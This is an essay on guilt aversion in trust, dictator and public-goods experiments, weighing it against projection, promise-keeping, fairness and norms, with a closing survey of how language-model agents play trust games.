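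Disclosure should help guilt-averse trustees cooperate. A trustor who reads that her partner would feel bad about disappointing her has reason to expect him to split the pot. He knows she has read this, so he also knows that taking everything would disappoint her. Under the formula, if the trustor is certain that the trustee will split the pot, he does so when G + R is at least ln(5/3), or about 0.51. The researchers could place 72 trustees in the disclosure group above or below this threshold with reasonable confidence, and 35 were above it. Guilt outweighed reciprocity in all 35, so the researchers call them high-guilt types.

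After disclosure, trustors left their money in the project 50 percentage points more often with a high-guilt partner than with a low-guilt one. In the 2022 version of the study, which reports the choices in more detail, high-guilt trustees also shared 46 percentage points more often than low-guilt ones. The trustor trusted and the trustee shared in 17 of the 35 pairs with a high-guilt trustee, but in only one of the other 37. Across all 72 pairs, this outcome rose from 11% in the first game to 25% in the second. Without disclosure, it occurred in 2% of pairs in the second game.

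About half of the high-guilt pairs still failed to cooperate, and beliefs seem to be a large part of the reason. In Attanasi and colleagues' data, 21 high-guilt trustees expected their partner to leave the money in and thought she put the chance of a split at 50% or more. Of these, 19 shared. Without disclosure, only 44% of the trustees whom the model predicted to share did so, compared with 88% of those who also held these two beliefs.

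Many trustees did not interpret trust as a sign of high expectations, although the prediction had assumed they would. Without disclosure, only 43% of the trustees who expected to be trusted thought the trustor put the chance of a split at one half or more. Unusually, this experiment measured both sensitivity to guilt and beliefs for the same person, so the researchers could distinguish a trustee who is insensitive to guilt from one who thinks nobody is counting on him.

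The questionnaire has weaknesses. The repayments were hypothetical. Since it asked trustees to imagine that they had already taken everything, it may have measured their wish to make amends as well as their wish to avoid guilt in the first place. Its eleven rows differed only in what the trustor expected, which may have suggested to some trustees that they should vary their repayments accordingly, although 38 of the 160 had a flat curve. Disclosure may also have worked partly like a promise, because a trustee who knows that his partner has read his generous answers may feel bound to live up to them, whatever he thinks she now expects.

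### Expectations in public-goods games

If people are guilt averse, wording in a public-goods game that raises what group members expect from one another should also raise their contributions. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2011) studied such framing effects and considered guilt aversion and reciprocity separately. Bracht and Regner cite this experiment as further evidence that people cooperate more when they think others expect more of them.

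Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016), in *Public goods games and psychological utility*, used an induced-belief design, which changes a player's second-order belief from outside, in this case by giving the player information about what the partner expected. They limited groups to two people to keep these beliefs simple. In the main version, each player stated a contribution for different possible expectations, so the researchers could see how one person's contribution changed with the expectation.

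Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015) include in their model a motive that works against guilt: surprise-seeking, the enjoyment of giving people more than they expected. For example, a passenger who thinks the driver expects a 10% tip may enjoy leaving 15%. A surprise-seeker may give less when expectations are high, because exceeding them costs more. Average giving can therefore hide guilt aversion. In their dictator game, about 70% of the dictators who responded significantly to expectations were guilt averse and about 30% were surprise-seeking. The two groups' responses cancelled out, so average giving showed no significant relationship with what recipients expected.

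Guilt aversion was much more dominant in the public-goods game, where it mattered more than surprise-seeking for 95% of the players with a statistically significant response. Average contributions also rose with the partner's expectation, both in this experiment and in a second version that compared different people with one another.

Dhami and colleagues also tested for guilt from blame, in which players care about the intentions that a partner attributes to them. Guilt from blame had a significant effect for at least 30% of players. But announcing the partner's expectation publicly, so that the partner knew the player had seen it, made no significant difference to average contributions. Men contributed less than women when the expectation was public, but not when it was private.

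Because players were told what their partners expected, they could not simply assume that the partner expected whatever they already planned to give, which makes this stronger evidence than a correlation with self-reported beliefs. However, a partner who expects a large contribution may well be planning to make one, so a player who contributes more after learning of a high expectation may be trying to match the partner's contribution, out of reciprocity or fairness. This motive can't arise in a dictator game, where the recipient contributes nothing, and that may be one reason the effect is clearer in public-goods games. Ellingsen and colleagues, who introduced the method, found almost no relationship between disclosed expectations and generosity in dictator and trust games.

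### How much people differ

Someone with a guilt sensitivity, θ, of 0.5 would pay up to 50 cents to avoid leaving another person €1 short of what they expected. A single choice in a trust game gives only a loose bound on θ. If simple guilt is the trustee's only motive, the 0.4/τ threshold for Charness and Dufwenberg's game implies that a trustee who rolls while believing that the trustor puts the chance of this at 54% has a θ of at least 0.74. One who keeps the money while believing that she puts it at 40% has a θ below about 1, so a θ of 0.9 would be consistent with both choices. The two percentages are the average guesses of trustees who rolled and trustees who kept the money when nobody could send a message.

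Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel (2011) estimated how much people are willing to pay to avoid guilt. False consensus, the tendency to assume that others think and expect what we do, complicates the estimate. If guilt-prone people also tend to believe that others expect a lot from them, a researcher who treats their beliefs as independent of θ will overestimate how strongly people respond to those beliefs. Bracht and Regner report that false consensus had a substantial effect in this study, and that guilt aversion remained significant after the researchers allowed for it.

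Attanasi and colleagues' questionnaire shows the spread more fully, though their G is on a different scale from θ. For a trustee with no concern for reciprocity, the θ threshold of 1 corresponds to a G of about 0.51 when the trustor in the €2 project is certain of a split. If the trustor thinks a split is only 50% likely, the required θ doubles, but the required G quadruples to about 2.04 because the formula squares the trustor's disappointment. In the disclosure group, 34 of the 72 trustees whom the researchers could classify had a G above 0.51. So just under half would share from guilt alone when a trustor fully expected it, and the rest would need some other reason.

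Most trustees appeared to have both motives. Of the 160, 123 had an estimated G above zero, 101 had an estimated R above zero, and 88 had both. Attanasi and colleagues cite two other trust game studies, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) and Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens (2018), in which more than half of the trustees were guilt averse. Neither study examined reciprocity, so some of those trustees may also have had both motives.

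A measure of guilt estimated from choices about money may have little to do with guilt as people ordinarily understand it, though Bracht and Regner's study offers some reassurance. A week before the game, participants completed an online questionnaire about everyday situations, many involving some wrongdoing or mishap, and rated how likely they were to react in particular ways. Those more prone to guilt were more likely to cooperate in the game.

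One of the two questionnaires that Bracht and Regner used separates feeling bad about what one has done from wanting to repair it. Of these, the tendency to feel bad was what mattered for cooperation. This fits the economists' focus on avoiding guilt rather than making amends for it.

### From correlation to cause

Most of this evidence is a correlation between what people do and what they say they think others expect. The theory requires the belief to influence the choice, but the choice may instead influence the belief. A trustee who has kept the money may find it comforting to think that nobody expected otherwise. One who has rolled may assume that most trustees would, and that trustors know this. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Asking about beliefs before the choice, as Attanasi and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem, because a trustee may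 already know what he will do.

Comparing the treatments in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment is a better test, because trustees did not choose their treatment. Two of the comparisons count against guilt aversion. When the trustor wrote the message, trustees' average guess about her expectations was about 58%, compared with 46% when nobody wrote. But slightly fewer trustees rolled when she wrote (39%) than when nobody did (44%).

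In the other comparison, the payoff from staying out rose from $5 to $7. When there were no messages, trustees' average guess barely changed, from 46% to 44%, but the proportion who rolled fell from 44% to 25%. Simple guilt does not explain this fall, because the trustee's choice affects the payoffs only if the trustor goes in, and the payoffs in that case were the same in both treatments.

Chance may account for some of this, since each treatment had fewer than 50 trustees, and the fall from 44% to 25% is only borderline significant. Still, both comparisons suggest that the 15 to 30 point gap in guesses between trustees who rolled and those who kept the money exaggerates how much beliefs matter. The figures for promises suggest the same. Trustees who made a promise rolled 46 percentage points more often than those who could have made one but did not, yet their guesses about what trustors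 expected were only 8 points higher.

Attanasi and colleagues list an imaging study by Chang and colleagues (2011) among those that found more sharing by trustees with higher second-order beliefs. But brain imaging does not settle whether those beliefs caused the sharing either, because brain activity recorded during a choice is another correlate of the choice and could reflect a belief that the choice itself has shaped.

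A more direct approach is to change the trustor's reasons for expecting a return. Engler and colleagues (2018) did this with a trust game that could end at random after the trustor sent her money. The trustee knew that the less likely the game was to continue, the less the trustor could expect to get back. As Attanasi and colleagues note, Engler and colleagues classified significantly more trustees as guilt averse than as reciprocal, but the change in trustees' second-order beliefs had only a small effect on their behavior.

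## Is it guilt, or fairness, promise-keeping or projection?

A trustee who shares and says that the trustor expected it may be projecting his own choice onto others, a problem called false consensus. The name is slightly misleading because, as Vanberg (2008) points out in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, people's inclinations do resemble each other, so it can be rational to treat one's own as evidence about strangers. The trustee may also share because he thinks it is fair or because he gave his word. All these motives can make generous people report high second-order beliefs, so economists have had to find ways to change one motive at a time.

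### Projection

To rule out projection, Ellingsen and colleagues used an induced-belief design. They asked recipients and trustors to guess what their partners' group would do, then showed each partner the guess.

In the dictator game, students in Stockholm divided 120 kronor, then about $15, in six banknotes. Each dictator decided behind a screen how many notes to leave in an envelope, so neither the experimenters nor the other participants could tell who had given what. Recipients had guessed the average gift, and the best guess earned 100 kronor. Dictators saw these guesses and knew that the recipients had not been aware they would be shown. Recipients might have exaggerated if they had known.

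In Bergen, other students played two trust games. In one, the experimenters multiplied the trustor's 50 kroner by five, and the trustee could return any multiple of 50. The other was Charness and Dufwenberg's game with the hidden die roll and no messages.

| Game | Pairs analysed | Average guess | Average behaviour | Correlation between guess and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | 32% of the money | 24% given | −0.08 |
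| Trust game | 88 | 41% of the money | 43% returned | 0.09 |
| Trust game with die roll | 44 | 43% of trustees roll | 61% rolled | −0.07 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that giving rises with the guess in a perfect straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. None of the three correlations differs significantly from 0. The Bergen result, in the last row, is the hardest to reconcile with guilt aversion because the experiment closely repeats the original. In the original, trustees who rolled had higher estimates of what trustors expected than those who kept the money. In Bergen, trustees who rolled had seen a lower average guess (42%) than those who kept the money (46%).

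These samples are too small to show that expectations have no effect. With 84 pairs, a measured correlation of −0.08 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.28 and 0.14. The experiment counts against a strong average effect but does not rule out a weak one.

Another objection is that the experimenters withheld information from recipients. Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015), in *Surprising Gifts*, note that a dictator who learns this may wonder what the experimenters are withholding from him. They ran further experiments in which everyone had the same information at every stage and recipients decided whether to disclose their guesses. Their main results held up.

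Ghidoni and Ploner (2020), in *When do the expectations of others matter?*, warned some participants that their expectations might be disclosed. These participants were, if anything, slightly more pessimistic than those whose expectations would stay private, so exaggeration may be less of a problem than Ellingsen and colleagues feared.

The most important reply comes from data on individual dictators. Khalmetski and colleagues first reproduced the Stockholm result with 191 dictators in Frankfurt, who had €14 each. The dictators gave 23% on average, and the correlation between their gifts and the disclosed guesses was −0.02. But each dictator had also stated in advance how much they would give for each of 19 possible guesses. For 54% of the dictators, the gift rose or fell significantly with the guess. When the researchers shuffled the gifts at random, only about 4% did.

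Khalmetski and colleagues explain both the guilt-averse and the surprise-seeking dictators with one formula. They assume that a recipient has a range of possible gifts in mind. An extra euro is a pleasant surprise compared with the smaller gifts she thought possible, and it reduces her disappointment compared with the larger ones:

value to the dictator of giving one more euro = s × (probability she put on a smaller gift) + θ × (probability she put on a larger gift)

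Here s is the dictator's taste for surprising people, and θ is his sensitivity to guilt. Suppose s is 0.6 and θ is 0.2. If the recipient thought there was a 70% chance of a smaller gift, giving the extra euro is worth 0.48 to him. If she was more hopeful and put that chance at 30%, it is worth only 0.32, so he gives less. If the two weights are reversed, the two values swap, and he gives more when she is more hopeful.

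The two groups only partly cancel out. Among dictators with a significant response, some raised their gift by an average of 58 cents for each extra euro expected, and the others lowered it by an average of 53 cents. If everyone else counts as unresponsive, the average dictator gives about 13 cents more per extra euro. When Khalmetski and colleagues randomly re-matched dictators and recipients 10,000 times, the average correlation was 0.10. Reliably detecting a correlation that small takes nearly 800 pairs, so ordinary differences in generosity must have helped to hide the effect in Stockholm.

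A list of 19 possible expectations may encourage people to vary their answers, but that would not explain why so many dictators gave less as expectations rose. *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games* (Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval, 2023) also cites a trust-game experiment by Bellemare and colleagues (2017) in which such a list produced results similar to those of a single ordinary decision.

Projection does still occur. Before learning the actual guess, the Frankfurt dictators estimated what recipients expected on average, and these estimates correlated with their gifts at 0.44. The gifts were almost unrelated to what their recipients actually expected. Any study that relies on players' own reports of their second-order beliefs is therefore likely to overstate guilt aversion, perhaps by a lot.

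Some studies do find an average effect of disclosed expectations. Ghidoni and Ploner mention that Reuben and colleagues (2009) found guilt aversion with a design similar to that of Ellingsen and colleagues. In Hauge's *Generosity and guilt* (2016), dictators gave more when recipients expected more.

### Promise-keeping

A promise commits the trustee and raises the trustor's expectations. Vanberg separated the two effects by switching partners after they had made their promises.

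He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs before they knew which of them would be the dictator. About 79% of them promised to roll. The dictator then faced the trustee's choice from Charness and Dufwenberg's game, with euros instead of dollars. Each participant went through eight rounds, always with new people.

In half the pairs, the dictator got a new recipient who had chatted with someone else. The dictator knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation, which dictators did in 96% of cases. Recipients did not know whether their partner had changed, so a recipient who had received a promise had the same reason to expect a roll whether or not her current dictator had made it.

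The table covers dictators who had promised their original chat partner that they would roll.

| Who had promised the recipient a roll | What the dictator thought she expected (0 to 1) | Dictators who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator himself | 0.80 | 227 of 309 (73%) |
| Another participant | 0.76 | 129 of 238 (54%) |
| Nobody | 0.62 | 29 of 56 (52%) |

Second-order beliefs barely differ between the top two rows, but dictators rolled 19 percentage points more often when they had made the recipient a promise themselves, which isolates the effect of the promise. In the bottom two rows, dictators had promised their recipient nothing. They thought she expected considerably more if someone else had made her a promise, but they were hardly more likely to roll.

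Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their word for its own sake. The evidence for this is strong, but the evidence that expectations don't matter is weaker, because the last row contains only 56 decisions. Given the standard errors, another person's promise could have raised the rate of rolling by up to 17 points or lowered it by up to 12. The recipients also had no decision to make, whereas a trustor gives up a sure payment because she is counting on her partner.

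Vanberg allows that people keep promises to avoid feeling guilty, but he disputes that disappointed expectations trigger the guilt. In his account, people feel guilty when they fail to meet an obligation, even if the other person never expected much.

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, kept the promise the same and used an unreliable random device to vary what its recipient could expect. If chance may prevent a promise from being carried out, the recipient has less reason to count on it, although the promisor has still given his word. Promisors were significantly more generous when recipients expected more. Because the promise did not vary, a wish to keep one's word can't explain the difference, but the comparison also does not measure how much a promise matters when nobody relies on it.

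The two experiments' results are compatible if promising makes people more sensitive to the expectations of the person they promised. Ederer and Stremitzer call this conditional guilt aversion. Suppose a dictator in Vanberg's game has a θ of 0.8 toward someone he has made a promise to and 0.4 toward anyone else. If he thinks the recipient puts the chance of a roll at 76%, he rolls only if his θ is at least about 0.53. He rolls for the person he promised and keeps the money when someone else made the promise, even though both recipients have the same expectation.

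Conditional guilt would also help explain why guesses had so little effect in Stockholm and Bergen, where nobody had promised anything. The strictest version, in which people feel no guilt unless they have made a promise, can't be right, because many of the Frankfurt dictators responded to expectations without having spoken to the recipient. A promise probably strengthens a sensitivity that some people already have.

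### Fairness

A trustee who dislikes unequal payoffs and one who dislikes disappointing people will usually both share, so a good test needs payoffs that give them opposite incentives. Stringhi (2026) did this by making the trustor richer.

In the control version, both players get €4 if the trustor stops. If she continues, the trustee can share, which gives them €8 each, or take, which gives him €11 and her nothing. A separate group played the same game with only the trustor's payoffs doubled, so she got €8 if she stopped and €16 if he shared.

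Guilt aversion predicts more sharing in the second version. Taking still gains the trustee €3, but it now costs the trustor €16 instead of €8. The minimum θ at which he shares falls from 0.375/τ to about 0.19/τ, where τ is the probability he thinks she assigns to his sharing.

Inequity aversion predicts less sharing in the second version than in the control. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, where α is the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead, taking is worth 11 − 11β to the trustee in both versions. Sharing is worth 8 in the control but only 8 − 8α in the second version, because it leaves him €8 behind. If α is 0.5, the minimum β at which he would share rises from 0.27 to 0.64.

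Each version had 32 trustors and 32 trustees, who played eight rounds with changing partners. Trustees shared 44.1% of the time in the control version and 20.3% of the time when the trustor's payoffs were doubled. The proportion of trustors who continued fell too, from 34.4% to 14.1%.

Based on trustees' average beliefs, simple guilt aversion does not predict the fall in sharing. Their second-order beliefs dropped from 35% to 20% in the second version, where trustors were richer. But 35% of €8 is €2.80, and 20% of €16 is €3.20, so the average trustee thought the trustor expected slightly more money in the second version. Averages can mislead when people's beliefs differ widely. Stringhi also classified the 64 trustees by their choices. By the published proportions, nine behaved as inequity aversion predicts and only one as guilt aversion predicts, while 25 always took the money.

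Inequity aversion doesn't fully explain these figures either. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is below 1. 11β − 8α then can't reach 3, so no trustee should share in the second version. Yet trustees chose to share one time in five. Some may have cared about the total, which sharing raised from €11 to €24, and some may have felt guilty.

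Another reading of the result combines guilt and fairness. A trustee may not feel very guilty about disappointing someone who started with twice as much as he did and hoped to end up with twice as much again. The simple guilt model doesn't account for how reasonable that hope was.

### Unreasonable expectations

People seem to judge whether an expectation is reasonable. In Balafoutas and Fornwagner's *The limits of guilt* (2017), dictators gave more as recipients expected more, until recipients expected about half the money. Beyond that point dictators gave less, and the researchers suggest that they saw such expectations as illegitimate and tended to punish recipients for asking too much. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval report that two other studies found the same inverted U, including one by Danilov, Khalmetski and Sliwka (2021).

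A fall in giving at high expectations is harder for simple guilt to explain than a levelling off would be. A dictator may refuse to meet an excessive expectation, but guilt gives him no reason to give less than he would have given to someone who expected less. An inverted U can also weaken a correlation, but it does not explain the Stockholm result. Only six of the 84 recipients there expected more than half, and leaving them out moved the correlation only from −0.08 to −0.01.

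Ghidoni and Ploner tested expectations directly against merit. Forty people spent five minutes adding up numbers. Sixty spectators, who had no money at stake, then decided which worker in each pair should get €6. They knew only which of the two had solved more sums and which was more confident of getting the reward. Excluding the few cases that spectators settled by a virtual coin flip, the better worker got the money 97.2% of the time and the more confident one 72.5% of the time. The second figure overstates the influence of expectations, since better workers tended to be more confident.

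Spectators largely ignored expectations when one worker had clearly done better, and gave them more weight when merit was a less clear guide. The researchers had predicted that expectations would matter most when merit supported them. The result suggests that expectations may have more influence in an ordinary dictator game, where nobody has earned the money and it is unclear what a fair gift would be, than in situations with an obvious right answer.

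### The expectations of bystanders

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's definition of guilt aversion requires a victim, someone who ends up with less than she expected. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval used three-player games with 288 participants in Lyon to test whether a victim is necessary.

Player A starts with 170 tokens, B with 100 and C with 30, and ten tokens are worth €1. A can send B 25 tokens, taken from her own money in some versions and from C's in others. B either passes on all 25 or keeps 20 and passes on five. The experimenters double whatever he passes on, and the money goes to A in some versions and to C in others. B makes a separate choice for each of four levels of confidence that another player might have in his generosity. That player is A for half of the participants in B's role and C for the other half.

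In some combinations, B was responding to the beliefs of a bystander who could neither gain nor lose from his choice. Under simple guilt, he has no reason to care what she expects. Yet 21% of participants in one such combination, and 24% in another, switched from keeping the money to passing it on as the bystander's expectation rose. Across all the games, the figure was 26%, with no significant difference between games.

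B might have treated the bystander's belief as a clue to what the affected player expected. To check this, the researchers ran new sessions in which B also saw the affected player's belief. The proportions in the same two combinations were 26% and 28%, so B was not using the bystander's belief merely as a clue to the affected player's.

Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval conclude that people feel guilty about doing less than someone believed they would, whoever bears the loss. But a bystander's belief is also evidence of how people normally behave, and B may simply want to do what is normal. *Descriptive Norms and Guilt Aversion* (Danilov, Khalmetski and Sliwka, 2021) addresses this problem. A dictator who learns what the recipient expects also learns something about what other dictators give, and he can infer the recipient's expectation from what others give. A study that reveals only one of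 the two therefore can't separate guilt from conformity.

Their remedy is to reveal expectations and the norm at once. In the 2018 version of the study, *Norms and Guilt*, both affected how much dictators gave, which suggests that expectations have some influence beyond what they reveal about the norm. Hauge's dictators likewise responded to moral standards as well as predictions, giving more when recipients thought that dictators morally ought to give more.

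### How common is guilt aversion once projection is excluded?

About 38% of all dictators in Frankfurt gave significantly more as the recipient's expectation rose, and 16% gave significantly less. In Lyon, 57% of the choice patterns were to keep the money whatever anyone expected, 5% were to pass it all on regardless, and 26% followed guilt aversion. Expectations thus influence a substantial minority of people even when projection is ruled out, but the promise and fairness experiments show that other motives can be stronger.

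The effect varies in size as well as direction. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval estimate that the average B would pay 0.31 tokens to avoid leaving someone one token short of what another player expected (θ = 0.31). In their games, passing on all the money costs B 20 tokens and spares the recipient a loss of 40, so B would need a θ of at least 0.5 to do it out of guilt alone, even if B was certain that everyone expected it. The average B's estimated θ is too low for that.

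## How do language model agents behave in trust games?

Most trust-game experiments with language models make the model the trustor. Guilt aversion mainly concerns the trustee, so these experiments test it only indirectly. They can still show whether a model sends money because it expects some back, and at least one recorded that expectation separately.

### Sending money

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, versions of GPT-3.5 and several smaller open models as trustors. These models are now several generations old. They played as 53 personas written by GPT-4, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. In the standard game they played, the trustor starts with $10. Before choosing how much to send, the model had to write out its beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the researchers could check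 whether the amount followed from the stated reasons.

GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average, compared with $6.00 for people in an earlier experiment. In a dictator version, where the other player still received triple the amount but could not send anything back, GPT-4 gave $6.30 and people gave $3.60. Since GPT-4 sent more when a return was possible, Xie and colleagues conclude that it anticipates reciprocity as people do. They describe GPT-4's trust as highly aligned with human trust, based on this result, its responses to risk, and its play over repeated rounds.

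The sizes of the two differences suggest otherwise, because the chance of getting money back added $2.40 to what people sent but only 60 cents to what GPT-4 sent. GPT-4 still sent about nine tenths as much when the other player could not return any money.

Altruism would explain this, because every dollar given up brings the other player three. Inequity aversion would not, because if the other player starts with nothing, a gift of $2.50 leaves both with $7.50, and someone who dislikes unequal payoffs has no reason to give more. GPT-4's average gift left it with $3.70 and the other player with $18.90. Guilt aversion could produce such a gift if GPT-4 believed the recipient expected that much. Because the gift is tripled, a guilt sensitivity (θ) of just over one third would be enough. But GPT-4 was not asked what the recipient expected. A model that had learned from human writing that generous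 answers are proper would also send similar amounts in both games.

How much a model sends also depends on the goal given in the prompt. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had six models play the trustor for ten rounds, with a fresh $10 each round. The trustee was a program that always returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled sum. The prompt told the model to be helpful, to maximise profit or to seek risk. The table gives average earnings as a share of the most a trustor could have earned if it had known the program's behaviour in advance.

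| Instruction, and share the trustee returns | o1-mini | o3-mini | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit, 50% | 67% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| Maximise profit, 100% | 33% | 40% | 70% | 75% |
| Be helpful, 50% | 89% | 98% | 85% | 97% |
| Be helpful, 100% | 79% | 96% | 74% | 90% |
| Seek risk, 0% | 13% | 0% | 60% | 57% |

A trustor that never sends anything finishes with $100, which is 67% of the $150 available from a trustee who returns half and 33% of the $300 available from one who returns everything. When instructed to maximise profit, o1-mini sent practically nothing and o3-mini sent at most about $1 a round. When instructed to be helpful, o3-mini sent more than $9 a round to the trustee who returned everything. When instructed to seek risk, it sent its full $10 every round to a program that never returned anything.

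These swings in the amounts sent reflect the instruction and the quality of the model's reasoning about repeated play. No social motive explains them, and neither does self-interest, since o1-mini would have earned far more by sending. Its written reasoning described the ten-round game as a "one-shot game" and assumed that the trustee would keep everything. Because it sent nothing, it never found out that this assumption was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 began from the same argument but then considered sending a small amount to test the trustee. The amounts depend on the instruction, so a preference inferred under one instruction would not carry over to another.

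If models send money because they trust their partner, giving them reasons for more trust should make them send more. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) tried several ways of building trust and measured the effect with 36 investment prompts, again with the model as trustor. Investments rose mainly for Gemini and hardly at all for the GPT and DeepSeek models. Some of the money a trustor sends may be an unconditional gift, as in Xie and colleagues' dictator game, and extra trust would not be expected to increase that part.

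Newer models differ in trust games far more than a shared theory of human motives would suggest. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without assigning personas. Affonso scored how much each model sent on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, while people typically send about half of their money. The average was 0.57 for Anthropic's models, 0.44 for Google's and 0.40 for OpenAI's. Affonso also recorded how much trustees returned, but the paper's results cover only sending.

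Imitation of human text does not explain this range by itself. The companies train on broadly similar writing, so a model that only reproduced it should send about as much as the average human. Affonso attributes the differences to the companies' later training, but the experiment did not vary that training, so it cannot confirm this. General altruism also explains the results poorly, at least for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.59 for trust, above the Anthropic average, but cooperated only 20% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas, public-goods games and similar situations.

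### What trustors expect back

A trustor who sends $7 may be counting on getting $10 back, or may not mind losing the $7. To tell which, a researcher has to ask how much the trustor expects to get back, which is the trustor's first-order belief. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) asked this of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, in *Social Priors*.

Kumar and colleagues first trained copies of the model on sets of more than 12,000 invented documents, including news articles, policy briefs and forum threads, about people who use AI chatbots. The sets covered the same situations but gave the users different motives. In one set, users mostly wanted to help others, and in another they mostly wanted to exploit them. The researchers call the copies trained on these two sets prosocial and antisocial, respectively. Two further sets served as controls.

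Each copy then received $10 and chose how much to send to a person, an AI agent or a user of an AI assistant. The amount sent was tripled, as usual. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each copy how much it would expect back if it sent the full $10. When the copies knew nothing about the other player's past, the prosocial ones expected larger returns than the antisocial ones from all three kinds of partner, and the gap was widest for users of AI assistants. The prosocial copies also sent more to people and to users of AI assistants. So far, this behavior is consistent with a trustor that cares only about its own money.

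The copies' predictions no longer matched their choices once the researchers added a record of the partner's earlier exchanges. After ten exchanges in which a user of an AI assistant had returned generous amounts, both kinds of copy predicted a return of about $15 on $10, but the prosocial copies sent about $8.60 and the antisocial ones sent $3.70. A repeat of the experiment with another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, produced a similar mismatch even without a record. Its antisocial copies predicted a slightly larger return from a stranger than its prosocial copies did ($13.20 against $12.60) but sent less ($1.10 against $3.40).

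All four predictions are above $10, so a trustor maximizing its average earnings should have sent everything. Risk aversion could make it send less, but would explain the gap only if the training had also changed how the copies treat risk. Altruism is a simpler explanation, since one group's documents described users of AI assistants as kind and the other's described them as exploitative. The prosocial copies also gave these users more on average in a dictator version of the game, where they could get nothing back.

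Another comparison points to reciprocity. The copies saw ten exchanges in which very little money had come back. The antisocial copies sent $0.08 when a person had decided how much to return and $7.19 when a random device had decided, although in both cases the other participant would keep whatever was not returned. Altruism and inequity aversion depend only on who ends up with what, so neither predicts this difference. Reciprocity does, because someone who chooses to keep other people's money has been unkind, while someone whose returns are set by a device has done nothing wrong. Simple guilt would predict a difference only if the two participants expected different amounts.

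The prosocial copies distinguished less between the person and the device, sending $4.30 to the person and $5.40 when the device decided. They had sent the person nothing after only three bad exchanges, so more evidence of exploitation made them more generous, which none of the motives predicts. A fixed preference seems to describe them poorly, because their response to bad treatment reverses as the list in their prompt gets longer.

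These experiments are unusually direct evidence of the influence of text, because the copies started from the same model and differed in the text about people they had been given. None of that text needed to mention a trust game. But the experiments do not test guilt aversion directly, because the researchers asked only for first-order beliefs.

### Returning money

Evidence about how models play the trustee is scarcer, and much of it comes from old or small models. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (the forerunner of Google's Gemini) in both roles between November 2023 and January 2024. In games played once, the models returned between 23% and 32% as trustees, compared with 17% for people. However, human returns vary a great deal between experiments, and a meta-analysis by Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin puts the average at about 37% of what the trustee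 receives, which is above the models' range.

In repeated games, Ou and colleagues found no stable pattern in how the models responded to their partners' moves. Both reciprocity and guilt aversion can predict such a pattern, since a large transfer may be a kindness or a sign of high expectations. The unstable responses are therefore evidence against either motive being a lasting trait of these models. Prompting the models to play as a selfish or an unselfish player also changed how they played.

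*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* reports that GPT-4o trusted and reciprocated at high rates almost regardless of the payoffs. Under simple guilt, a trustee reciprocates when its guilt sensitivity, θ, exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs. Its choices should therefore change with the payoffs unless its θ is above the threshold for every set of payoffs.

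*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies whether gossip helps self-interested agents to cooperate, and includes figures for agents that played a repeated trust game without it. GPT-4o Mini sent 39% of its money as trustor and returned 67% of what it received as trustee. A return of two thirds gives both players the same gain. If the trustor sends $3, the trustee receives $9, and sending back $6 leaves each of them $3 better off. Inequity aversion predicts this result if players compare their gains. Guilt aversion predicts it too if the trustee thinks the trustor expects an even division, and so does the imitation of a common rule about sharing. (An average of 67% could also come from a mixture of much larger and much smaller returns.)

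Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sent 1% and returned nothing. Its partners sent so little that it had almost nothing to return, so this result doesn't show that it is an untrustworthy trustee. When a model plays against copies of itself, a reluctant trustor can leave little evidence of how the trustee would have behaved if it had received more.

Repeated games also give a selfish trustee a reason to return money, because the trustor may otherwise stop sending it. That reason disappears in the last round. Affonso reports last-round behavior in ten-round cooperation games, mainly prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games rather than trust games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate barely changed, from 56% to 57%.

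Gemini's collapse is what one would expect from a player that cooperates for the sake of later rounds. Claude's behaviour needs another explanation. Unconditional altruism does not fit well, because across all rounds Claude cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and less than 5% of the time after its opponent defected. Reciprocity predicts this pattern, and guilt aversion may too, since an opponent that has just defected presumably expects little in return. The numbers are rough, because Affonso ran each of the strongest models only once against each programmed opponent in each game.

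### Human-like play without human motives

A model's returns could closely match human returns without having the same cause. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, gave a language model short profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and asked it to make choices in ten game roles, including trustor and trustee. They then searched for the scores that best reproduced 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people. Scores for only three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough for a close match. Scores fitted to a person's choices in some games also predicted that person's choices in a game not used for the fitting.

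Jackson and colleagues did not include guilt among the five economic traits they tried, and the profiles did not mention what a partner expected. A model can therefore produce a realistic range of human returns by playing a described character, without a guilt term. They warn that a good fit does not establish what motivates people, and the same caution applies to the model.

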